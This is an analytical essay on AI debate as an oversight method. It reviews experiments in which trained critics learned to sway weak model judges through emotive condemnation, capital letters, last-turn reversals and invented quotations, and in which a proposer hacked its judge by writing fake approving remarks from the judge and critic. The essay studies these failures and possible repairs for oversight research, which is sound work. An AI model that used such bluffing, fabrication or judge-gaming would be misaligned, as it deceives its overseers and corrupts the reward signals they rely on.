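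The closest experiment involves an AI with no opponent. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For about half of the participants, the chat window began tagging manipulative replies after the chatbot's third reply. Participants could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the motive behind it.

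Without this help, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points with it. The help therefore removed about 78% of the effect, more than the 68% needed to break even against the stronger manipulation in the earlier model. This is good evidence for the 2018 defence, and it covers tactics such as flattery and emotional pressure, which most research on factual corrections leaves out.

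Exposing manipulation would be harder for Bob than it was for the interface. The tags were reliable because the chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing, and the interface read that plan. Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Bob would have only the text, unless he could read Alice's internal activations, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Unlike the interface, he would also gain from accusing his opponent, and Alice could dispute the accusation, which the chatbot never did. Even with the interface's advantages, the tags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to follow its advice.

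Timing and detail may explain part of the success. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tells users what they want to hear. The more detailed labels, which described this behaviour and its effects, changed how people saw the AI, but no label made its advice less influential. A general warning seems to help less than pointing out a particular sentence, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

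Smith and colleagues did not test what happens when the interface wrongly accuses an honest chatbot. This matters because an accusation can protect a judge from manipulation but can also make people less likely to give up a misconception. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk 2,144 people out of misconceptions. It had less success with those who had read a warning that it was politically biased.

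A direct test could keep Liu and colleagues' method and add replies that the original experiment lacked. Some judges would read a manipulative debater and an ordinary rebuttal, as in the original. Others would read the same debater and a rebuttal that names the trick and explains why it is irrelevant. Both rebuttals would be the same length, because the opponent has to give up some of his argument to make the accusation. A third group would read a fair debater whom the opponent falsely accuses. Each story would be debated in both speaking orders, and in some debates the accused would get to answer.

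Comparing the first two groups gives an estimate of *r*. If the manipulation shifts verdicts by 8.6 points after an ordinary rebuttal and by 4.3 points after one that names it, naming it removes about half the effect. The third group shows how much a rule that encourages accusations would hurt an honest debater.

The main obstacle is the number of judges the comparison would need. If the effects are as small as those Liu and colleagues found, then by a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of naming the manipulation would require about 1,000 judges if naming it removes the whole effect, and about 4,000 if it removes half. Asking judges for a probability before and after each turn would probably reduce the number needed. Stronger manipulation would reduce it further, and the most relevant kind would come from a debater trained against opponents who are allowed to point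 out its manipulation.

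## A trained critic that won with harsh, emotive language

Liu and colleagues instructed their debaters to use tricks, but training alone can also produce a manipulative debater. In 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau reported training AIs to debate solutions to mathematics problems. The critic, which argued against each solution, learned to condemn even correct ones in harsh, emotive language, and the judge, a weaker model, increasingly agreed with it. The researchers present this as an early progress update. The results come from a single random seed (one draw of the chance elements in training), though their other experiments gave similar results.

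### How the runs worked

The debates followed a format called propose, critique, decide. A proposer writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and a judge decides whether the solution is valid. The two-turn form ends after the critique. In the four-turn form, the proposer answers the critique and the critic then gives a final response. The critic speaks last in both forms.

In the 2018 design by Irving and colleagues, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposer here has the same freedom, but the critic does not, because it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the proposal. If the proposal is correct, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

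The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a model from Alibaba, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. Each training step used 64 questions, with eight debates per question. The researchers estimated that a run of 100 steps cost about $250, so training a manipulative critic doesn't require a large budget.

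Two comparison runs had no critic. In one, the proposer earned its reward by matching the known answer, which should give about the best result that training can achieve. In the other, called consultancy, the judge rewarded the proposer after reading only the proposal. Unlike the consultants described earlier, this proposer chose its own answer. The researchers expected consultancy to do worst, because a weak judge often can't tell whether a solution is right. In the debate runs, they used the known answers only to measure progress.

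### Better proposals and worse verdicts

With the weaker judge, proposals became more accurate in both forms of debate. On questions held out of training, their accuracy fell between that of the two comparison runs, as the researchers had hoped. The researchers care most about this measure because a developer would probably use the trained model to write proposals, with no debate afterwards.

However, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals.

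The researchers found in the transcripts that the critic had learned to attack every proposal severely, repeatedly calling it inadequate in emotive terms and with little basis. In the four-turn form, it also learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and condemn it in the final turn, after the proposer had used its only rebuttal.

Proposals kept improving even though the judge rejected so many good ones, because the training method compared the eight attempts at each question with one another, so only differences in reward mattered. Suppose that half the attempts are correct, and that early in training the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The average acceptance rate is 65%, and correct attempts beat it by 25 percentage points. If the judge later accepts only 20% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, correct attempts still beat the average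 by 7.5 points, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a related study of debate in 2026, also makes the general point that proposals can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as its verdicts remain informative on average.

It seems risky to accept a manipulated judge on the grounds that only the proposals matter, an argument the researchers acknowledge could be made. In mathematics, they could check that the proposals were still improving, but on questions without known answers, nobody would notice the training signal weakening. The model that makes the proposals also plays the critic, so it has practised browbeating a judge.

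The researchers repeated the runs with the debaters' own model, Qwen, as the judge. At the start of training, this judge could tell correct proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly. The same pattern still appeared, but more slowly and less severely, so a stronger judge seems to have delayed the problem without preventing it.

Other debate training has had better results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that model judges answered reading questions more accurately when the debaters had trained to win. In that experiment, each debater had an answer to defend, whereas this critic only had to attack.

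The choice of problems may also have encouraged bluster. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had nearly mastered this collection before training began. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or under 600 words, which made the task harder. When most proposals are correct, a critic has few real errors to find. Harder problems would give it more chances to win honestly, though it would still gain nothing by admitting that a solution was right.

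### The advantage of speaking last

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the format. The critic has no incentive to be honest, and it has a last-mover advantage because nobody can reply to it.

Evidence from other studies on speaking order is mixed. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last, but the first speaker had the advantage with Liu and colleagues' human judges and in the group discussions studied in *When Order Matters*.

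*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested the last-mover advantage more directly. In some debates, the second debater could read and answer the first one's latest argument, while in others both wrote at the same time. The judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening stance, and that later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt.

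Neither of those studies trained its debaters. Training can teach a critic to save its attack for the end if that helps it win, whereas an untrained critic has no particular reason to wait. So the lack of a last-mover advantage in untrained debates is weak evidence about what training would produce. The models and tasks also differed, so training may not be the whole explanation.

Substitutes for training that take less compute could also miss the problem. Arcadia Alignment generated many critiques of each solution and favoured those that worked best on the judge. On average, this made the proposals no more accurate than an ordinary critique did. But the group acknowledges that its method cannot reveal tricks that a model learns on some questions and then applies to all of them, such as condemning every proposal.

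### Unanswered and unanswerable manipulation

A debater who speaks last can win with a manipulative message because the opponent has no turn left to answer it, even though a good answer exists. A manipulative message can also win because no answer would restore the right verdict, which is the concern behind the original objection to debate.

Irving and colleagues (2018) imagine a debate that continues until one side resigns because it believes that no further statement could change the judge's mind. Under this rule, a capable debater would never lose to an attack it could answer, so any manipulation that still won would be unanswerable. Training runs usually have a fixed number of turns, however, so the last statement goes unanswered.

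The runs by Wells and colleagues show manipulation that went unanswered. They don't test whether it would still have worked after a rebuttal, because the critic always had the last turn before the verdict. Even when the critic attacked early in the four-turn form and the proposer replied, the critic could then attack again.

The critic held back its attack until the proposer could no longer reply, which is a small hint that replies would have helped. If they had no effect, the critic would have had little reason to wait. Kenton and colleagues also saw a weak judge pay more attention to the mathematics once the proposer had the last word. But the late reversal may have worked because agreeing at first made the critic seem fair-minded and its later condemnation more convincing. With one random seed, the habit could also have developed partly by chance.

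A direct test would be to give the proposer one more turn in debates the trained critic won, then ask the judge to decide again. The debates should include both wrong and correct proposals. The table shows invented figures for three possible results.

| When the judge decides | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| After the critic's final attack | 20% | 5% |
| After a reply, if the attack had merely gone unanswered | 80% | 10% |
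| After a reply, if the attack is unanswerable | 20% | 5% |
| After a reply, if the judge follows whoever spoke last | 80% | 75% |

The last row shows why the test must include wrong proposals. If the judge simply follows the last speaker, an extra turn for the proposer makes the judge accept correct and wrong solutions alike. A researcher who looked only at correct proposals would mistake this for a successful rebuttal.

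The proposer could probably have rebutted the critic in many of these debates. The critic often complained that a solution fell short of a complete proof, but the researchers scored proposals by whether they reached the right answer. The proposer could have replied that the question asked for a number, and shown how to check it. The complaint may even have been true, since the length limit left little room for a full proof, but it would still have been irrelevant, like Alice's remark about the cold pupils.

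This possibility also makes it harder to know how much the emotive wording mattered. The judge may have responded to the harsh tone, to the critic's confidence, or to a stricter standard of what counts as a valid solution. The researchers think the language swayed the weak judge, but they didn't test the same criticisms in neutral wording. They also say that changing the judge's instructions might reduce the problem, which would be surprising if tone were the only cause.

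### Two possible repairs

Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. As with accusations of manipulation, the judge would have to rule on each such claim, and the proposer could gain by calling sound criticism spurious.

Researchers who train models to check mathematical proofs have faced a similar problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that a checker could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a second model to assess a checker's criticisms, but tells it to compare them strictly with an expert's assessment and not to grade the proof again. The questions that debate is meant for often have no expert assessment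 to compare with.

A penalty for spurious criticism could still work where the dispute is narrow. If the critic says that line 4 divides by zero, even a weak judge may be able to check line 4. It is much harder to show that a general claim of inadequacy is spurious, because it doesn't identify a particular flaw. The penalty would therefore work better if every criticism had to identify a specific step.

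The researchers' other suggestion is simultaneous final statements, where neither debater sees the other's last statement before writing its own. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe an earlier use of simultaneous statements, in debates between human experts on physics puzzles that OpenAI ran in 2019. They had both debaters write at the same time because they worried about advantages from speaking first or last. They also noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a dishonest argument and not present their own, so their rules required each side to do both.

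Simultaneous statements remove the critic's advantage, but they don't let anyone answer its attack. A critic could still agree at first and condemn the solution at the end, and the proposer, writing at the same time, would have to guess the accusation. Forbidding new accusations in the final statement would deal with this more directly. Liu and colleagues similarly let rebuttals reinterpret earlier evidence but not add new evidence.

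Wells and colleagues doubt that such patches will together make the format robust. Each may stop one exploit only for a subtler one to appear. Dai worried about the same thing in 2019 when discussing fixing a system after every successful hack. If some attacks are unanswerable, changing who speaks last won't help against them.

### From a language model to a human judge

Llama 3.1 8B may be an unusually easy judge to sway. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers. When a user presented another model's full reasoning for a different answer, the models switched to that answer 56.1% of the time on average. When the models judged the two answers side by side, they chose the other model's answer 43.6% of the time.

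The most effective challenge asserted what the answer should be without giving any reasoning, and the models gave in 84.5% of the time. They gave in 75.7% of the time even when their original answer had been correct. The three Llama models gave in at least 93% of the time, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B was not one of those three, and defending one's own answer to a user is different from judging two debaters. Still, these results make it less surprising that a Llama judge gave in to a forceful critic.

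People and model judges may respond differently to the same language. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which language models penalised expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A critic that never admits doubt would then have a bigger advantage with a model than with a person. Model judges can also be harsher. When *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared judgements of debate speeches, some models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the models gave lower scores overall and drew sharper distinctions between strong and weak speeches.

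A human judge would also remember earlier debates. After watching a critic condemn fifty solutions in a row, most people would stop treating its condemnation as evidence. The Llama judge couldn't notice this pattern because it read each debate with no memory of the others and wasn't updated during training. This trick would therefore probably lose its effect faster on people. But training a critic against people would select for different tricks, including ones that depend on human emotions, and these runs don't measure how well those would work.

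Models' weaknesses matter even if people are the intended judges. Human time is limited, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A debater could then be rewarded for an attack that works only on the model.

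## Debate training with word limits and an extra rebuttal

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported debate training that went much better than the runs by Wells and colleagues. Their judge stayed accurate for far longer with a critic than without one, but they had to limit how much the critic could write. They also tested whether it helps to let the other debater answer the critic, which Wells and colleagues couldn't test because the critic always spoke last in their runs.

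### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a system in training learns to exploit errors in its reward signal, getting more reward without doing the intended task better. When the reward comes from a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking. Typically, the reward keeps rising while the quality of the work falls. On most work that needs debate, a developer would see only the rising reward, so Kenton and colleagues used problems whose final answers they could all check. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students.

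The debaters were copies of a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. A developer using today's model to supervise the next one's training would be in a similar position. Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so Bob had real mistakes to find.

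In the simplest runs, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it with no critic. In the debate runs, Bob criticised the solution before the vote, and in some Alice also wrote a rebuttal. As in the runs by Wells and colleagues, one comparison run rewarded Alice for matching the known answer. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only their final statements.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of judge hacking, because a judge that accepts everything is usually right if most solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same numbers for wrong solutions, then

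MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The table applies this to invented figures for 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hacked | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Hacked by Alice | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 |
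| Hacked by Bob | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 |

After Alice hacks the judge, it is still right 72% of the time, but its MCC falls by more than two thirds. The MCC falls about as far when Bob bullies the judge into rejecting good work, so MCC can be used to detect hacking by either side.

### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising, while her accuracy peaked and then declined. She learned to write comments as if she were the judge or Bob, who wasn't taking part. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

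In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answered 128 because she assumed letter 9 would come first after lunch. But it could come later, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. Alice's solution also included remarks from an imaginary Bob who couldn't find any flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer.

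With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining, and she no longer impersonated anyone, though she still took shortcuts. Her peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when she trained on the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

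The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more. This seems right, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only half of their training data improved Alice's solutions, so slower learning, rather than Bob's criticism, could explain some of the stability. But Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, and her accuracy then held steady, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The results also come from only three runs without a critic and four with one.

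### The critic without a word limit

All of these debate runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues told Bob the limit in his instructions and reduced his reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. The same rule applied to Alice's rebuttals, but not to her solutions.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

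This concession is significant because it comes from researchers with some of the most favourable results for debate. Alice and Bob were the same model, so they were about equally capable, but this didn't protect the judge. However, Alice had no turn to answer Bob, so the failure doesn't show that a reply would have been useless.

The word limits seem to have helped by leaving less room for manipulation. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements in 2018 for a different reason, so that the opponent could object before a manipulation was complete. That cannot explain the benefit in most of these debates, because they ended with Bob's critique and nobody could object to it. In terms of the earlier model, the limits reduced *m*, the strength of the manipulation, but did not increase *r*, the share that a rebuttal removes.

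Bob still tried to manipulate the judge within the limit. He used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for flaws he called catastrophic and irrefutable. He was more aggressive with a limit of 150 words than with lower limits, and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up. In most runs he was instructed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded. He ended up behaving the same way in a run where he was instructed to attack, so the reward evidently mattered more than the instructions.

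The judge resisted most of this because it could check the mathematics. In one debate, Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence, and Bob claimed she had contradicted herself over a special case. The judge rechecked the algebra, found she had handled the case properly and rejected the objection. In another debate, Alice's answer depended on a quantity reaching its lower bound. Bob explained in well under 100 words that no positive numbers could make it reach that bound. The judge confirmed this and correctly ruled against her.

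The judge also had a written instruction to ignore persuasive language, much like the instructions courts give jurors. Kenton and colleagues don't report a run without it, so we can't tell how much it helped. A weakened version of the judge had the same instruction and was still easy to sway.

A critic may not be able to explain a subtle error clearly in 100 words. Kenton and colleagues worry that their word limits may have blocked some useful criticism along with the bluster. They didn't measure this directly, but runs with different limits reached similar peak accuracy. If short critiques had seriously hurt the judge's accuracy, we would expect a limit of 150 words to work better than 50. With so few runs this is weak evidence, and it may not apply beyond competition problems, where an error often comes down to one bad step. Explaining an error in two weeks' worth of research could take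 pages.

Restricting Alice's format was less successful. In runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues asked her to write in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than with free writing and then fell faster. They suspect the format distracted her from the mathematics.

A word limit also does little to prevent short manipulative remarks. The remark about pupils who sat through January in their coats takes fewer than 25 words, so a debater could make it twice within the strictest limit.

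### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

In preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge, giving Alice a rebuttal brought no advantage, apparently because a single critique was enough to keep the judge accurate. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself and had to rely more on the debate.

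The rebuttal now made a clear difference. The judge's MCC fell most without a critic, less with one, and least when Alice could also reply. Alice was likewise least accurate without a critic and most accurate with the rebuttal. When trained with the weak judge and the rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate as with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. The weak judge's MCC still declined during training, at about the same rate as the ordinary judge's with only a critic, but from a lower starting point.

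When Alice had no rebuttal, Bob learned to bluff. He invented quotations from her solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals, and the weak judge tended to believe him. When Alice could reply, Bob kept bluffing, and she responded with bold type, capitals and accusations too. Kenton and colleagues say they had not hoped for this behaviour from either debater. However, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

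The improvement in MCC means the judge became better at telling Alice's correct solutions from her wrong ones, which suggests that it wasn't simply siding with whoever spoke last. This is the best evidence so far that a reply can undo some of a trained critic's effect on a judge.

It is harder to say which part of Bob's manipulation the reply undid. Alice can easily rebut an invented quotation by pointing out that she never wrote it, and the judge can check her solution. Bob's capital letters contain no claim to refute, so Alice's capitals may have just cancelled out their effect. That would be a fragile defence, because it depends on both debaters using capitals about equally well. Researchers could separate these effects by limiting Alice to unemphatic rebuttals and seeing whether the judge still improves.

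Slower learning may again have contributed, because adding a third turn reduced the share of training data that improved Alice's solutions from half to about a third.

Kenton and colleagues don't report how much of Bob's influence a rebuttal removed, but they could estimate it by having the judge decide the same debates again with some turns removed. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions when it sees only the solution, 30% after Bob's attack and 70% after Alice's reply. The reply has removed about 56% of the attack's effect, measured in log-odds. The test would again have to include wrong solutions, where Alice's reply misleads the judge.

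In their blog post, they argue that Bob's conduct mostly doesn't matter, because they would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. By this comparison, the method is working correctly even when Bob lies. They admit, though, that Bob's attempts to hack the judge don't inspire confidence. Their argument also depends on the model behaving like Bob only when it plays Bob, and nobody has yet measured whether it becomes more manipulative outside that role.

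### Extra rounds in other experiments

Arcadia Alignment also tested rebuttals with its low-compute substitute for training. For each question, the group selected from 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, using a weaker judge that answered only yes or no. The 28 questions were programming tasks, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

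On the programming tasks, choosing solutions only by the judge's approval made them more convincing but less accurate, which researchers call overfitting to the judge. Adding a critic reduced this overfitting on the programming tasks and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs.

On the Lean questions, the rebuttal made the judge less accurate and much more willing to accept proofs. We would expect both effects if the judge believed a confident defence that it couldn't check. It is hard to tell by reading whether a computer will accept a Lean proof, and the instructions for the rebuttal prohibited any admission of error. A rebuttal may therefore help when the judge can compare it with something, such as a program's output on a small example, and do harm when the judge has to take it on trust. This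 is only a plausible guess, because there were so few questions.

The judge may not check a critique even when it looks easy to check. One programming task asked for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. The submitted program used a guessed formula. One critique contained several small test cases and the mistaken conclusion that they all matched, and it left the judge 59% confident in the program. According to a second critique, the correct answer for a centre with two endpoints attached was 4, but the program gave 6. The judge's confidence then fell to zero.

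Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the program does fail on that case. But the calculation is wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and then four on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict by trusting this calculation, and a critic could present a wrong calculation just as confidently against a correct program.

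Rebuttals made no overall difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In the model pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. This conflicts less with the DeepMind result than it seems to, because Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used critics that had not been trained to win and could agree with a solution. These critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, so there were few invented objections for a rebuttal to expose.

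Their experiments also suggest that a critic can make a judge worse by leading it to check less for itself. With one pair of models, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. A critic that had learned to bluff could easily mislead such a judge.

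Arcadia Alignment found that stronger critiques made little difference on average. This seems to conflict with preliminary runs at DeepMind, where a fixed critic was no better than no critic. The different methods may explain this. Alice can learn what a fixed critic overlooks over many steps of training, whereas Arcadia Alignment only chose among existing solutions.

### Convincing a judge of the truth

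A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how a capable opponent can still fail. They trained only Bob, this time using the known answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for correctly saying whether Alice was right, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too unlikely to change its verdict.

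The experiment didn't involve manipulation, and a judge that has already fallen for some might be harder still to bring round.

Hacking also seems to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than her ability to find correct answers. They suggest this is because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a manipulation that survives rebuttal on a few questions could also work on many others.

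When a machine judge decided questions with checkable answers, rebuttal repaired a useful part of the damage, but the judge still got worse. Kenton and colleagues expect subjective tasks to be more difficult, since persuasive arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones there. In mathematics, the judge can recover from an attack by reworking the disputed line, but it has no equivalent check when it is swayed by sympathy for the cold pupils.

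## Other limits on what the judge is shown

The word limits in the DeepMind experiments reduced manipulation by shortening every critique. Other rules restrict which kinds of text reach the judge. These rules are the most direct answer to the objection, because a manipulative remark that never reaches the judge has no effect for a rebuttal to undo. But they also keep out text the judge needs.

Suppose Alice gives the council's judge this argument:

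> Pupils sat through January in their coats because the last official hesitated. The drawings rate the roof for five times the weight of these panels. Will you make these children wait again?

The pupils wore coats because the boiler had broken, so her explanation is false. The drawings give that rating only for the old building, but the panels would go on the east wing. The last sentence makes no factual claim.

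### Verified quotations

In Michael and colleagues' 2023 debates, two people argued about a science fiction story that the judge had not read. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The interface highlighted genuine quotations so judges knew they were exact. Debaters revealed 3.5% of a story on average, yet judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

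This rule stops debaters from inventing evidence. It would have helped Alice in the DeepMind runs where Bob made up quotations from her solution. But debaters can still mislead with genuine quotations. Alice can quote the caretaker's log to show that pupils wore coats, and the drawings to show the roof's rating. She has nothing to quote about the hesitant official, but she can still blame him in the free text that makes up most of each turn, and finish with her question.

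The consultancies suggest that verified quotations do little to protect the judge without an opponent. Consultants could quote twice as much per turn as a debater, but those arguing for the wrong answer still deceived judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the consultant to produce the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

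Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of the mistakes in debates to rhetoric and style. This is mildly reassuring, but 8% is only about two debates, and the judges had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand. The researchers also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies, which training might find.

Arnesen and colleagues kept verified quotations, marked with tags instead of highlighting, in the debate training that improved their judge's accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debaters argued about factual claims rather than fiction, and they cited reference sources instead of using verified quotations. The judge can see from a citation where to look, but the debater is free to paraphrase the source, which an exact quotation doesn't allow.

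The judge loses little under the rule as long as debaters can add their own explanations. If they could only quote, Bob could show that the permit covers rooms 1 to 12, but he couldn't explain that these rooms are all in the old building unless a document said so. The rule also requires a source that the debaters didn't write. Such a source may not exist when an AI system reports on its own research, because the system may have run the experiments and kept the logs itself.

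### Explicit claims and cross-examination

In their 2019 work at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters in free-text debates could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from their weakest points. They therefore required each debater to support a position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. The opponent objected to particular claims, and the next round covered only one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate based on the final round. In one example, a dispute over whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 narrowed to whether there are one or two between 5 and 10.

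Under these rules, Alice might write: "(1) The drawings rate the roof for five times the panels' weight. (2) So the roof can carry the panels." Her closing question isn't a claim, so she has to drop it. She could still include the cold pupils among her claims, but Bob could object that this claim doesn't support her answer.

Short claims are often ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. If "the roof" means the roof of the old building, claim 1 is true but claim 2 doesn't follow. If it means the roof of the east wing, claim 1 is false. Alice can choose whichever meaning suits the objection she faces. Barnes and colleagues saw this in a physics debate about a melting iceberg, where "the iceberg" sometimes included the air trapped inside it and sometimes didn't.

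Their solution was cross-examination. Bob can question a copy of Alice saved when she made the claim, so the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. He asks whether "the roof" includes the east wing. If the copy says yes, he attacks claim 1, and if it says no, he attacks claim 2. If several copies disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater chooses to quote.

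The team found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. In the mathematical version of debate, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. It can also hurt an honest debater, because the rules allow a debater to ask copies of the opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge only one answer. If Bob's copies make a single mistake, Alice can choose to show that answer.

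Cross-examination works against manipulation that depends on changing the story, but not against an appeal to sympathy, because every copy of Alice will confirm that the pupils were cold.

A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. If the next round must be about one of those claims, the honest debater has no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a fix in which each round also includes the question of which answer is better given everything said in that round. Bob can make the next round about that question and explain there why the cold is irrelevant. But the judge then has to weigh the claims together, and sympathy can influence that broader judgement more easily than a decision about a permit. The 2019 rules also let judges read earlier rounds for context, so the judge may still see the claims about the pupils when deciding the final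 claim.

### Asking only about a small final claim

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also reduces what the judge reads, because a person answers only the last question in the debate. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further.

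Suppose the last claim is that the permit covers room 14, and Bob gives it a probability of 0.9. Alice says this is too high. If the judge reads the permit and answers no, Alice gains 0.9 and Bob loses 0.9. If the judge answers yes, Alice loses 0.1. The judge sees a question and a line of the permit, but none of Alice's three sentences. Alice must also supply the final piece of text without seeing the debate that led to it, so she cannot adapt it to that debate.

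The stakes rise by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 4 and four rounds, the final question can be worth 256 times as much as Alice's opening answer. This helps an honest debater recover from earlier losses, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on a single human judgement.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge could read in principle. One debater writes out a computation as a series of simple logical steps, and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. The judge reads only that step's number, its output and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper also proves that, for every problem efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.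 That number can't grow more slowly if the answer depends on every part of the input.

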